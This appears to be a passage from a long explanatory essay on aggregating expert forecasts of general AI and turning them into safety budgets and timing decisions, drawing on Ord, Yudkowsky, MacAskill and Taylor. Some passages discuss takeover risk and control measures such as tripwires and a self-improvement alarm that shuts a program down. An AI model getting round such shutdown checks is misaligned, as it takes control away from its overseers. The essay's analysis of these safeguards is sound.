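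The arithmetic mean preserves the dissenter's view because it treats the ten forecasts as if one, chosen at random, were right. There is then a one-in-ten chance that the right probability is 50% and a nine-in-ten chance that it is 1%. The dissenter contributes five of the mean's 5.9 percentage points. He would still contribute five if the other nine said 0.1%, and the mean would fall only to 5.1%. This is useful if he may have seen something that the others haven't, or if the planner mainly wants to avoid missing a real danger. It is a weakness if anyone can get onto the panel by being loud, because a single crank who says 100% will keep the mean at 10% or more.

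If the dissenter changed his answer from 50% to 100%, or to 2%, the median would stay at 1%. This is useful when extreme answers are likely to be unreliable, for example because someone misread the question, typed 50 instead of 5 or exaggerated to influence the result. The median is a poor choice when the extreme answer is the information the planner is looking for. It can also jump suddenly, from 1% to 50% when the number of dissenters rises from four to six. A planner who watches only the median may therefore miss a shift in opinion until most of the panel has changed its mind.

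The geometric mean of odds takes account of how sure the majority is. Moving the nine sceptics from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the arithmetic mean, but it lowers the geometric mean from 1.6% to 0.2%. This drop is reasonable if the sceptics have good grounds for such confidence, but if they write 0.1% only to mean "very unlikely", a loosely chosen number has too much influence. A single answer of 0% also makes the result zero, whatever the other answers are. The median ten-year answer to AI Impacts' question about occupations was zero, so an analyst could not have used this method without first changing many of the answers.

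The arithmetic and geometric means also differ in how they respond to new evidence. Suppose a laboratory publishes a result that all ten experts consider five times as likely if general AI is less than ten years away. Each expert multiplies their odds by five, so the sceptics move from 1% to 4.8% and the dissenter from 50% to 83%. The arithmetic mean of the new probabilities is 12.7%, but if the planner had averaged first and then multiplied the odds of her 5.9% by five, she would have got 23.9%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 7.4% in either order.

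The arithmetic mean's two answers differ because the result should also affect how much she trusts each expert. The dissenter thought general AI was probably near, so he had more reason than the others to expect such a result. She gets 23.9% if she gives him more weight for this success, and 12.7% if she keeps the weights equal.

The arithmetic mean is easier to use for a whole timeline. Anna gave 2027–2031 a 10% chance and Marek gave it 1%, and for 2032–2040 they gave 20% and 14%. The means for the two periods are 5.5% and 17%, which add up to 22.5%, the same as the mean of their chances for 2027–2040. With the geometric mean of odds, the results for the two periods add up to 20.0%, but the result for 2027–2040 is 21.6%, so someone has to adjust them to make them consistent.

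### Which rule forecasts best

One advantage of the arithmetic mean is that its Brier score, where lower is better, is mathematically guaranteed to be no worse than the average score of the panel's members. If general AI did not arrive within ten years, the ten experts' scores would average 0.025 and their mean forecast would score 0.003. If it did arrive, their scores would average 0.907 and the mean forecast would score 0.885. But the mean can still do worse than the panel's best member, who would score 0.25 if general AI arrived.

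Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, compared several rules on forecasts from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events with known outcomes. Their proposed rule did better than several widely used alternatives. It resembles the geometric mean of odds but then pushes the result further from 50%, a step called extremising.

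Extremising makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If ten people have each found a different reason to think an event 70% likely, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more than 70% confident. If they all have the same reason, their agreement doesn't justify going above 70%.

Applying this successful rule to the planner's panel would give the dissenter even less weight. If the planner raised the combined odds to the power of 1.5, a moderate amount of extremising, her probability would fall from 1.6% to 0.2%. To justify this, she would need to believe that the nine sceptics had largely separate reasons, and they probably don't if they have all read the same debate about language models.

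The tournament's results may also not carry over to general AI. Most questions in such tournaments close within months, so analysts can score hundreds of them and adjust the rule to fit, but the first arrival of general AI is a single event. Suppose nine experts said 1% and one said 50% on each of 100 unrelated questions. The arithmetic mean would imply about six events and the geometric mean fewer than two, so counting the events would give a fair idea of which rule was better. A single arrival, or a single decade without one, can't show whether 5.9% or 1.6% was the better estimate. To test the rules on comparable questions, researchers would need many forecasts about inventions decades away, and they would have to wait decades for most of the answers.

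### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that can favor a minority's answer without anyone knowing in advance who is well informed. People give their own answer and predict what share of others will agree with it. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

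One of their examples was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but many people think so because it is the state's best-known city. Suppose that 65 out of 100 people say yes. They see little reason for doubt, so they predict that 90% will say yes. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people get this wrong, so they predict 70%. The average prediction is then 83% for yes and 17% for no. Since 35% said no, about twice as many as predicted, the method picks no, which is correct.

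The method works because the people who know the answer also understand why others get it wrong. Across 490 questions about subjects including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

Suppose that 20% of researchers expect general AI within ten years, while researchers as a whole predict that only 8% of their colleagues do. The method would side with the 20%. But nobody can look up the answer, as they can for the question about Philadelphia, and the method can't tell whether the dissenters know of results that others haven't seen or simply belong to a community whose size outsiders underestimate.

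Publicity could also reverse the result. In 2001 few researchers had heard of the small projects, so they might have underestimated how many people believed in them. By 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories were constantly in the news, and researchers might well have overestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with those leaders. The method could then reject the minority view because the view was well publicized, even if the evidence for it had improved.

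Nobody has tested this method or the averaging rules on one-off events decades away. The method also requires respondents to predict what share of their colleagues would give each answer, and the main surveys of AI researchers, including those by AI Impacts, didn't ask for this.

### The case for a broad timeline

Each of these methods gives the planner one probability for one period. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related argument about the whole timeline in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. He thinks that when experts keep disagreeing, people should spread their probability over a wide range of years instead of asking whether timelines are short or long.

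Ord gives two reasons against being confident of a narrow range. The first, which is close to Elga's, is that someone this confident must think equally intelligent and well-informed people are very unlikely to have seen something he missed, although they will have done so about half the time. The second is that many of these people work in other fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge the evidence they have.

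The second is that the experts' own timelines are broad, even when their reputations suggest otherwise. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord thinks summarizing this forecast as "four years" would mislead almost everyone, since most people would take it to mean between three and five.

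Ord also compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their ranges overlapped a good deal. He suggests that a planner could reasonably average the probabilities the three forecasters gave to each year.

Averaging forecasters' probabilities gives a different result from averaging their dates. Suppose one forecaster is sure that general AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is sure it will arrive between 2050 and 2060. The average of their central dates is about 2042, a year both rule out. Averaging their probabilities gives each period a 50% chance and the years between them none, so the planner can see that she has two different situations to prepare for.

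Ord's own forecast is for "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. He suspects that part of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of a timeline like this one.

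A critic could object that a range of 3 to 100 years is too easy to reach. Anyone can learn that experts disagree and spread their probability widely without reading any of the arguments, and little that could happen in the next few years would prove them wrong. A mixture also keeps bad forecasts along with good ones. If one expert's late date depends on an estimate of computing power that has since proved ten times too low, including it widens the timeline without improving it. Kelly warned more generally that people who overlook how often experts influence one another will be too quick to decide that a divided field calls for suspending judgement.

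Ord could answer that a forecaster with a broad timeline still makes definite claims. A one-in-five chance within five years is far above the 1% that Marek gave to 2027–2031, and Marek would need good reasons to reject it. The forecaster can also revise a broad timeline as evidence comes in. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier, which could mean that both are learning or only that they have become more polite to each other.

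The objection is still right that a planner should consider breadth after reading the arguments, not instead of reading them. Suppose the planner studies her ten experts' reasons and decides the dissenter is twice as likely to be right as any one of the sceptics. If she counts him twice, the arithmetic mean rises from 5.9% to 9.9%. If she instead finds he misunderstood the question and removes him, the mean falls to 1%.

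## How stakes and leverage turn a probability into a share of effort

The planner with ten experts puts the chance of general AI within ten years at 1.6% or 5.9%, depending on how she averages their answers. To decide how much of her budget to spend on that possibility, she also needs to know what is at stake and how much her spending would improve the outcome if general AI did arrive that soon.

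### Two cautious estimates for one bridge

In 2001 Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to explain how stakes should affect planning. In his example, cautious investors assume that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, while cautious engineers assume that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. If the forecast is 10,000 vehicles a day, the investors plan for 5,000 and the engineers for 100,000. Both groups can believe the forecast, but they depart from it in opposite directions because investors lose money if traffic is light, while the bridge may collapse if it is heavy.

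Yudkowsky thought that technology forecasters were usually cautious in the way investors are. They assumed that an AI would improve slowly and with human help, and that someone could shut it down if the first version went wrong. He wanted designers to assume that an AI might improve itself in weeks or hours, without help, and that they would have no chance to correct a serious mistake. A design that survived those conditions should also survive easier ones, just as a bridge built for tanks can carry a minivan. He also thought the fast case was the most likely one, but a designer could follow his advice without agreeing.

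He then compared two AIs. One controls a city's traffic and is responsible for the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians. The other has advanced nanotechnology and could affect billions of lives and humanity's whole future. By strict arithmetic, he wrote, a 0.1% chance of the second should count as much as a 100% chance of the first. He did not show his working, but about six billion people were alive in 2001, and 0.1% of that is six million, roughly the number who would depend on the traffic system.

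Yudkowsky added that he was "not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian" and meant only that stakes should count alongside probabilities. That principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't determine how to divide the work. If engineers know how to make traffic systems safe and nobody knows how to make the powerful AI safe, equal expected losses don't justify equal spending. He acknowledged that designers can make their assumptions so severe that the problem becomes impossible to solve, and he recommended overdesign especially where it takes few extra resources.

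### Eurisko and the burning atmosphere

Yudkowsky's example of a lack of caution was Eurisko, Lenat's program that could modify its own rules. According to Yudkowsky, the only safeguard when Lenat first ran it was that runaway self-improvement was impossible. If it had begun, nothing in the design would have influenced what happened next. By 2001 the danger seemed absurd because Eurisko's kind of AI had turned out to be a dead end, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew this when Lenat switched it on.

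He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project's work on atmospheric ignition, for which he cited a three-in-a-million chance. That figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the writer Pearl Buck, who had talked to the physicist Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a passage from the article in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was "slightly less". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability and wrote that ignition was "simply impossible".

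The physicists knew less than this in 1945. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Edward Teller raised the possibility of the bomb igniting the air at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took a train to discuss it with Compton, and they decided they needed more experiments. Bethe estimated that the bomb would produce too little heat and pressure to ignite the air. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so he could not rule ignition out before the first test.

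The paper that Yudkowsky cites, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, came a year after that test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to very hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation, and found that the loss was always greater. They had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they estimated it from the size of the nucleus. Experiments at Oak Ridge later showed that fusion was less likely than they had estimated, so they had erred on the side of caution. Yudkowsky wrote that calculations after the test "definitively proved" ignition impossible, but Wiescher and Langanke report that the fear lasted throughout the testing programme, as the bombs grew larger.

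Bethe's view is compatible with this history. The air could not have caught fire, and the physicists' probability described their uncertainty, which shrank as they calculated and measured. Similarly, a 5.9% chance of general AI within ten years describes what the planner knows, and new evidence could soon raise or lower it substantially.

The comparison with Eurisko is weaker in one respect. Physicists could calculate the energy gained and lost. Yudkowsky likened a bomb's critical mass to the intelligence a program would need to keep improving itself, but nobody had a unit for that intelligence, so Lenat could not have written an equivalent paper.

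He could have installed an alarm, though, like the one Yudkowsky described. Suppose a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. A counter would page the programmers and shut the program down if it made 50,000 within 24 hours. This would miss a program that needed only a few large improvements, and Yudkowsky expected almost every alarm to be false. But the counter would be simple to write, and the programmers would want to know about such a jump anyway. A precaution that takes this little work can be worthwhile at a probability too low to justify hiring even one researcher.

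### From a probability to a budget

Most safety work takes more resources than a counter, so a planner has to choose between kinds of work. The choice depends partly on leverage, which is how much a unit of safety work improves the outcome if general AI arrives at a given time. Suppose she divides her effort between preparing for near arrival, within ten years, and preparing for late arrival, any time after that. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that general AI will arrive eventually and that work on one case doesn't help with the other.

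She should expect diminishing returns, because the first researchers on a problem can take the most promising ideas. A common way to represent this is with a logarithm. Each doubling of the effort on a case then adds the same benefit, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. If *p* is the probability of near arrival, *A* and *B* are the leverage of near and late arrival, and *x* is the share of effort that goes to near arrival, the expected benefit is

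*pA* ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*)*B* ln(1 − *x*).

At the best split, she gains nothing by moving a little effort in either direction. This means that *pA*/*x* = (1 − *p*)*B*/(1 − *x*), which gives

*x* = *pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*).

Each case's share of the effort is therefore proportional to its probability multiplied by its leverage. If near arrival has ten times the leverage of late arrival, then at a probability of 1.6% it gets 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.984), or about 14% of the effort. At 5.9%, it gets 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.941), or about 39%. The planner's choice of averaging method can thus nearly triple the near case's share.

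If returns are constant, so that the hundredth researcher is as useful as the first, she should instead put all her effort into whichever case has the larger product of probability and leverage. That is near arrival only if its leverage is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times that of late arrival, which is about 62 times when *p* is 1.6% and 16 times when it is 5.9%.

| Leverage of near arrival compared with late | Share at 1.6%, logarithmic returns | Share at 5.9%, logarithmic returns | Share at 1.6%, constant returns | Share at 5.9%, constant returns |
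|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.6% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 times | 4.7% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 times | 14% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 times | 33% | 65% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 times | 62% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Both assumptions have odd consequences. With logarithmic returns, giving a case no effort is infinitely bad, so every case gets some effort, however unlikely. With constant returns and tenfold leverage, the whole budget moves from late arrival to near arrival once the probability of near arrival passes 9.1%. Other curves lie in between. If the benefit grows with the square root of the effort, then with tenfold leverage the near case gets 2.6% of the effort at a probability of 1.6%, and 28% at 5.9%.

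Diminishing returns are most plausible for a field as a whole, so a single funder should consider what the rest of the field is doing. Suppose that 100 researchers already work on safety, 10 of them on near arrival, and the funder can hire 20 more. If the right share for near arrival is 39%, about 46 of the 120 researchers should work on it, including all 20 recruits. If the right share is 14%, the total should be about 17, so 7 of the recruits should work on near arrival.

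Someone choosing a job usually can't divide their time so finely. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney recommends that people specialise, even if they agree on how likely general AI is to arrive by any given date. He thinks people at the leading AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, while secondary-school pupils should concentrate on later dates.

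### Whether near arrival has more leverage

The factor of ten in these calculations is only an assumption, but it could be justified by arguing that early arrival is much more dangerous. Suppose general AI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived within ten years, and a 2% chance if it arrived later. If the same effort removed the same fraction of the danger in each case, effort spent on early arrival would have ten times the leverage. Delaney similarly argues that people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall should expect much of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, when the world has had the least time to prepare.

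He also gives the opposite argument for people who think catastrophe is very likely. If early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster whatever anyone did, work on it would achieve little, and it would be better to prepare for later dates, when people have a chance. High danger therefore increases leverage only if people can still reduce it.

Another argument for preparing for near arrival is that fewer people will have had time to help. Suppose that 100 researchers work on safety today, and that another 900 will join them only if general AI arrives late. Suppose also that doubling the number of researchers preparing for a case is worth the same amount in both cases. The best plan then divides all 1,000 people in proportion to the probabilities. If the probability of near arrival is 1.6%, 16 of them prepare for it, and if it is 5.9%, 59 do. They must all come from today's 100 researchers,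 so near arrival gets 16% or 59% of the present effort.

This calculation assumes that the 900 would come anyway. The argument fails if they come only because today's researchers recruit and train them. If each person who works on late arrival brings in nine others, the best shares for near arrival fall to 1.6% and 5.9%, the same as the probabilities. Much of the dispute over leverage depends on how much of the field's growth results from work that people do now.

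Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives both sides of this argument. It reports that effective altruism, a movement that supports much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, tenfold growth would take 10 to 24 years. More time would therefore give the movement more money, researchers and knowledge. But governments and other institutions would also have longer to notice the danger, so they would be more likely to deal with it without the movement's help.

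The movement's growth increases its leverage only if the movement grows faster than everyone else's efforts. If returns are logarithmic, a group that does 1% of the work today and 1% of the work in a field ten times larger in 2036 makes the same difference at both times.

Planners can also usually predict the near future better than the distant future. In 2026 they know which companies and methods would probably produce general AI if it arrived within a few years, and they can study the systems those companies have already built. This argument hardly applied in 2001, because nobody knew what kind of program general AI would be. Each extra person would have made a larger proportional difference then, since Yudkowsky was his institute's only expert, but would have been more likely to work on the wrong design.

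MacAskill and Taylor compare cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They argue that the value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in the chance of takeover multiplied by the value of the future that people would then have. The argument for near arrival usually omits the second factor, but lowering the risk by one percentage point achieves less if the survivors are likely to end up under a dictatorship.

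To estimate the value of that future, each of them gave four probabilities for each date: the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. The product of the four is the future's value as a fraction of the best possible future's. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's were 0.044 and 0.068.

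Taylor and MacAskill disagree by a factor of four or five about how good the future will be, but by much less about how its value depends on when general AI arrives. A future after a 2035 arrival is worth 29% more than one after a 2027 arrival on Taylor's numbers, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

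Both also rated 2035 above 2045. The published advantage for 2035 on Taylor's numbers is 93%, based on a value of 0.14 for 2045. But her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to nearly 0.16, and the unrounded products give an advantage of about 75%. The 2045 case scores lower partly because she thinks China is more likely to dominate AI by then, and she puts the risk of extreme concentration of power under a Chinese lead at about 50%. If she had given China the same risk as the United States, her chance of avoiding such concentration in the 2045 case would have been about 94% instead of 75%. A planner who disagrees with her about Chinese and American institutions could therefore rank the dates differently.

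Forethought presents the estimates as rough, and MacAskill and Taylor write that a slightly different model, or guesses made on another day, could have put the 2027 case first. They still think researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated early. Funders probably have more leverage in the 2035 case, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly and because funders might later be able to pay for AI workers and rapidly increase their number. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour the 2045 case. Such improvements matter only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, and they think humanity is more likely to avoid one if general AI comes late.

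The planner's division is different because 2027 and 2035 both fall within her ten years. For work against takeover, Forethought places the most leverage two to ten years ahead, which supports giving her near case some advantage over her late one. But MacAskill and Taylor never estimate how much more risk people could remove in one case than in another, so she can't get a factor of ten from their work. If she uses a factor of three instead, near arrival gets 4.7% of the effort if its probability is 1.6%, and 16% if its probability is 5.9%.

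Delaney finds the reasons for concentrating on early arrival "a bit stronger". He suggests acting as though general AI will come at the 30th percentile of one's timeline, which is the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance it will have arrived. For Anna, whose timeline had a median of 2050, that date is 2040. For Marek, who had the same median but thought early arrival much less likely, it is about 2045 if he spreads his probability evenly over the 2040s. Neither would be preparing mainly for arrival in the next ten years. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic, since in theory a planner should consider every date.

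### When a probability is too small to count

If high stakes can make up for a low probability, someone who exaggerates the stakes enough could justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a thousand lives. You put the chance that he can do it at one in a trillion, so you refuse. He then promises to save a quadrillion lives. Multiplying that number by one in a trillion gives an expected thousand lives saved, so by strict arithmetic you should hand over the wallet, even though he has given you no new evidence.

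People have good reason to act on risks of 1% to 10%, whatever the stakes of general AI may be. At these probabilities, builders of general AI are therefore not in the stranger's position, even though they too promise or threaten something enormous and ask people to act before they can prove it. Someone who ignored a separate 1% risk of disaster every year would have about an even chance of suffering at least one disaster in 70 years. Events with such probabilities also happen often enough to surprise forecasters, as when an AI won the Olympiad gold medal to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

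The planner should still ask where her number comes from. If she completely rejects the answer from the one dissenter on her panel, her probability falls from 5.9% to 1%. With logarithmic returns and tenfold leverage, that would still justify putting about 9% of the effort into the near case.

The size of the stakes also largely cancels out when the planner compares near arrival with late arrival. Humanity's future is at risk in both cases, so a larger estimate of its worth increases both sides by the same factor. MacAskill and Taylor's ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 come from differences in how well they expect the future to go, and would be the same if the future contained a thousand times as many people. To give half of the effort to a case with a one-in-a-million chance, the planner would have to claim that it had about a million times the leverage of the alternative, and nobody has offered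 evidence for a difference anywhere near that large.

Pascal's mugging is a more serious problem when she compares general AI with something else, as Yudkowsky did in 2001. A one-in-a-thousand chance isn't absurdly small, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. But his arithmetic sets no lower limit on the probability. He reached 0.1% by comparing billions of lives with millions, although he also mentioned humanity's entire future. If that future held a thousand times as many people as were alive in 2001, a one-in-a-million chance would have the same weight as the traffic system's certain benefit, and if it held a million times as many, one in a billion would be enough.

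He avoided this conclusion by not following the arithmetic strictly, but he gave no rule for when to stop following it. His comparison therefore gives a planner a reason to look into a 0.1% chance of disaster, but no way to decide how much of a national budget to spend on it.

Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. Compton's limit of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths among the about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, which seems reasonable during a war that was killing millions. But the physicists had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, so nobody could have told whether the true figure was three in a million or one in three million, and the chance that they had made a mistake was surely greater than three in a million.

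Despite the calculations, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the number from Buck's article in 1975 when he warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air and the oceans. Inside Science reports that Bethe published a rebuttal and that the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory had to answer the claim for the Department of Energy. The director replied that extremely cautious calculations had shown such a reaction to be completely impossible.

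Teller's original worry differed from the stranger's promise because it concerned a known kind of reaction, and a few physicists could investigate it with little effort. When their calculations showed that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, they had a reason to lower the probability, however terrible the outcome would have been. If a claim about general AI seems to have a probability of 0.1% or less, a planner can likewise pay someone to look for evidence that would change the estimate, and wait for the result before giving the claim a share of her main budget.

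## Whether to start safety work now or wait

After deciding how much effort to devote to the possibility that general AI arrives soon, a planner must still decide when to make that effort. A researcher who starts in 2036 will know more about general AI than one who starts in 2026, but may be too late. Funders have argued about this tradeoff since the field had only a handful of people, and some of the work they argued about is now old enough to evaluate.

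### What changes with the date of the work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) begins with a reason to wait. Ord imagined a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that some other risk was more serious, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Ord called this nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would reduce it.

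Other effects favour an early start. People heading in the wrong direction lose less if they find out sooner, so Ord wanted early work on what he called course setting. Lasting improvements in a person's skills or an organisation's efficiency are also worth more when made early, because there are more years to use them.

Money and support can grow, too. Ord thought invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. The second estimate depends on fast growth for a long time. An hour's worth of new support would become about 95 hours after 25 years if it grew by 20% a year, but only about 11 if it grew by 10%. Ord expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined, and he warned that a movement that grew too quickly might change its values or collapse.

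Finally, some tasks have to be done in order. Builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, however many of them there are. Deep research may also have to be done in sequence, but Ord was less certain about this effect than about the others. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

| Kind of work | What it loses if people misjudge the future | What it gains from an early start |
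|---|---|---|
| Designing safeguards for one type of AI | Nearly everything, if general AI is another type | Time for steps that must follow one another |
| Working out which dangers matter most | Little | A better direction for all later work |
| Training researchers | Whatever they learned about the wrong methods | More years in which to use the rest |
| Recruiting people and raising money | Little | Growth, until the easiest recruits have joined |
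| Investing money for later | Little | A few per cent a year |

Ord concluded in 2014 that people should spend the next decade mostly on finding a better direction, building skills and growing the field, and leave most research on particular risks to later decades. He thought research on a particular risk could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times the value. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic standing or keep supporters interested.

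Ord's advice to postpone some research depended on his view that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, which he based on the medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey. But if the median is 26 years away and the yearly chance of arrival is constant, there is a 23% chance that general AI arrives in the first ten years, before most of the research he wanted to postpone would be done.

That small chance of early arrival doesn't by itself overturn Ord's advice. Suppose a year of research done when the danger is close is worth 1. On Ord's guesses, if general AI comes late, a year of research now is worth 0.1 and a year of recruiting now is worth 10. If general AI comes within ten years, research now is worth 1 and recruiting is worth nothing, because the recruits arrive too late. A planner who gives early arrival a 5.9% chance would value the research at about 0.15 and the recruiting at 9.4. Even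 if research had ten times the leverage when arrival is near, it would be worth only 0.68.

This result assumes that the recruits will find useful work. A field that recruits for decades without doing research has no results to attract people with and nobody to teach them. Ord's exceptions therefore matter a great deal, and a planner can't simply choose recruiting over research.

### The 2011 argument about tools

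Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued more bluntly for waiting in a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute. The two edited the transcript together, as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn wanted the institute to develop tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky compared this work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

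Tallinn agreed, but said he put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even if it isn't the ideal time to look, because doing nothing seemed much worse to him.

His answer explains why he cared about the problem, but not why tools designed in 2011 would work. A dying patient has a strong reason to pay for research, but that doesn't give him a reason to take a drug that chemists designed before anyone knew which disease he had. Karnofsky thought that people who understood so little about the danger should work on other important problems rather than do nothing.

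The comparison with Facebook also has a weakness. In 1976, when nobody could have designed Facebook, two cryptographers published a method for agreeing on a secret key over an open line, and websites still use descendants of it. Early work can remain useful after the technology changes if it solves a problem that the later technology also has. Tallinn needed to show that tripwires solve such a problem.

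Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested on the same call that researchers at Google or Facebook might have insights in the next few years that would change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system was. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, and that their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

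Amodei and Karnofsky were right that ideas about AI would change. Deep learning came to dominate the field over the following decade. But some of Karnofsky's own expectations also became outdated. He expected people to write general AI once they understood intelligence, as they had written the best chess programs of the time. He doubted that a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error without a perfect simulation of the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero later taught itself chess from the rules alone, and the language models of 2026 learned from enormous amounts of text, with further training by trial and error. Neither man on the call could foresee the future machine well enough to design for it, and this supports Karnofsky's conclusion better than the reasons he gave.

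Karnofsky also proposed a way to test whether the institute had special insight into intelligence. If it did, he said, it should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for one disease have uses elsewhere. But a product would have given the institute quick evidence of whether its ideas worked, which early safety researchers mostly lacked.

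### Training people before anyone needs them

In his 2006 draft on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for starting early. He cited a "ten-year rule" from research on expertise, which says that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing at four, but his first outstanding symphonies came 13 years later. Yudkowsky therefore wanted people to start training full-time years before the world urgently needed them. He doubted that a foundation could make up for a late start by suddenly offering a hundred million dollars.

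A student who starts in 2026 would be ready in 2036. The planner with ten experts would put the chance that this is too late at 1.6% or 5.9%. The median safety leader, who gave even odds of general AI by 2033, would think it more likely than not. The rule is a strong argument for early training only if general AI is far enough away for the students to finish, but close enough that nobody can wait for the next generation. The rule also depends on people knowing what to teach. Someone who spent 2001 to 2011 learning to design programs with hand-written goals would have had a lot to relearn.

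In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues accepted that it would be easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer, so they recommended work "whose benefits will compound over time". They listed theory, risk models and better institutions. They also included research on copying human brains into computers, because a copy of a person with known motives might be safer than a newly designed mind. They said their institute was too small to do all this and hoped to start the work with conferences, papers and visiting fellowships.

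Some items on the list fit the advice better than others. Better forecasting methods are useful whatever kind of AI arrives. But a proof that a certain program can rewrite itself without changing its goals becomes more valuable over time only if other researchers can build on it and general AI turns out to resemble that program.

### The goal systems of 2001

Yudkowsky wrote his 2001 book for a machine that his own institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped to create by about 2010. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) recalled that its founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI dated its turn towards safety to around 2003, though Yudkowsky was already working on the problem in his 2001 book.

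In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described an AI that would derive all its lesser goals from one overriding goal. It would treat its programmers' description of that goal as a draft and correct it as it learned what they had meant. Ben Goertzel of Webmind called the book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) faulted the institute's guidelines for relying on words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without giving rigorous standards for them. Only a superintelligent machine could apply the book's full definition of friendliness, since it would have to know most human minds well enough to separate what all people share from what is peculiar to each. Until a machine could do this, its programmers could teach it whatever values they liked. Hibbard also thought that Yudkowsky's model of intelligence,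 which rested on reasoning with probabilities, neglected learning from experience and reward.

The leading systems of 2026 don't contain a goal system of this kind. As Hibbard had expected, they learned their behaviour from examples and rewards, and the companies that built them chose what to reward. The book's idea that a machine should treat its stated goal as an imperfect guide to what people want does resemble ideas in later research. But researchers outside the institute developed those ideas in their own mathematics, so the resemblance doesn't show that they needed the book.

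Yudkowsky's views changed quickly too. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that in late 2002 he had looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and seen what was wrong with them. He decided he had to understand the problem far better before building anything.

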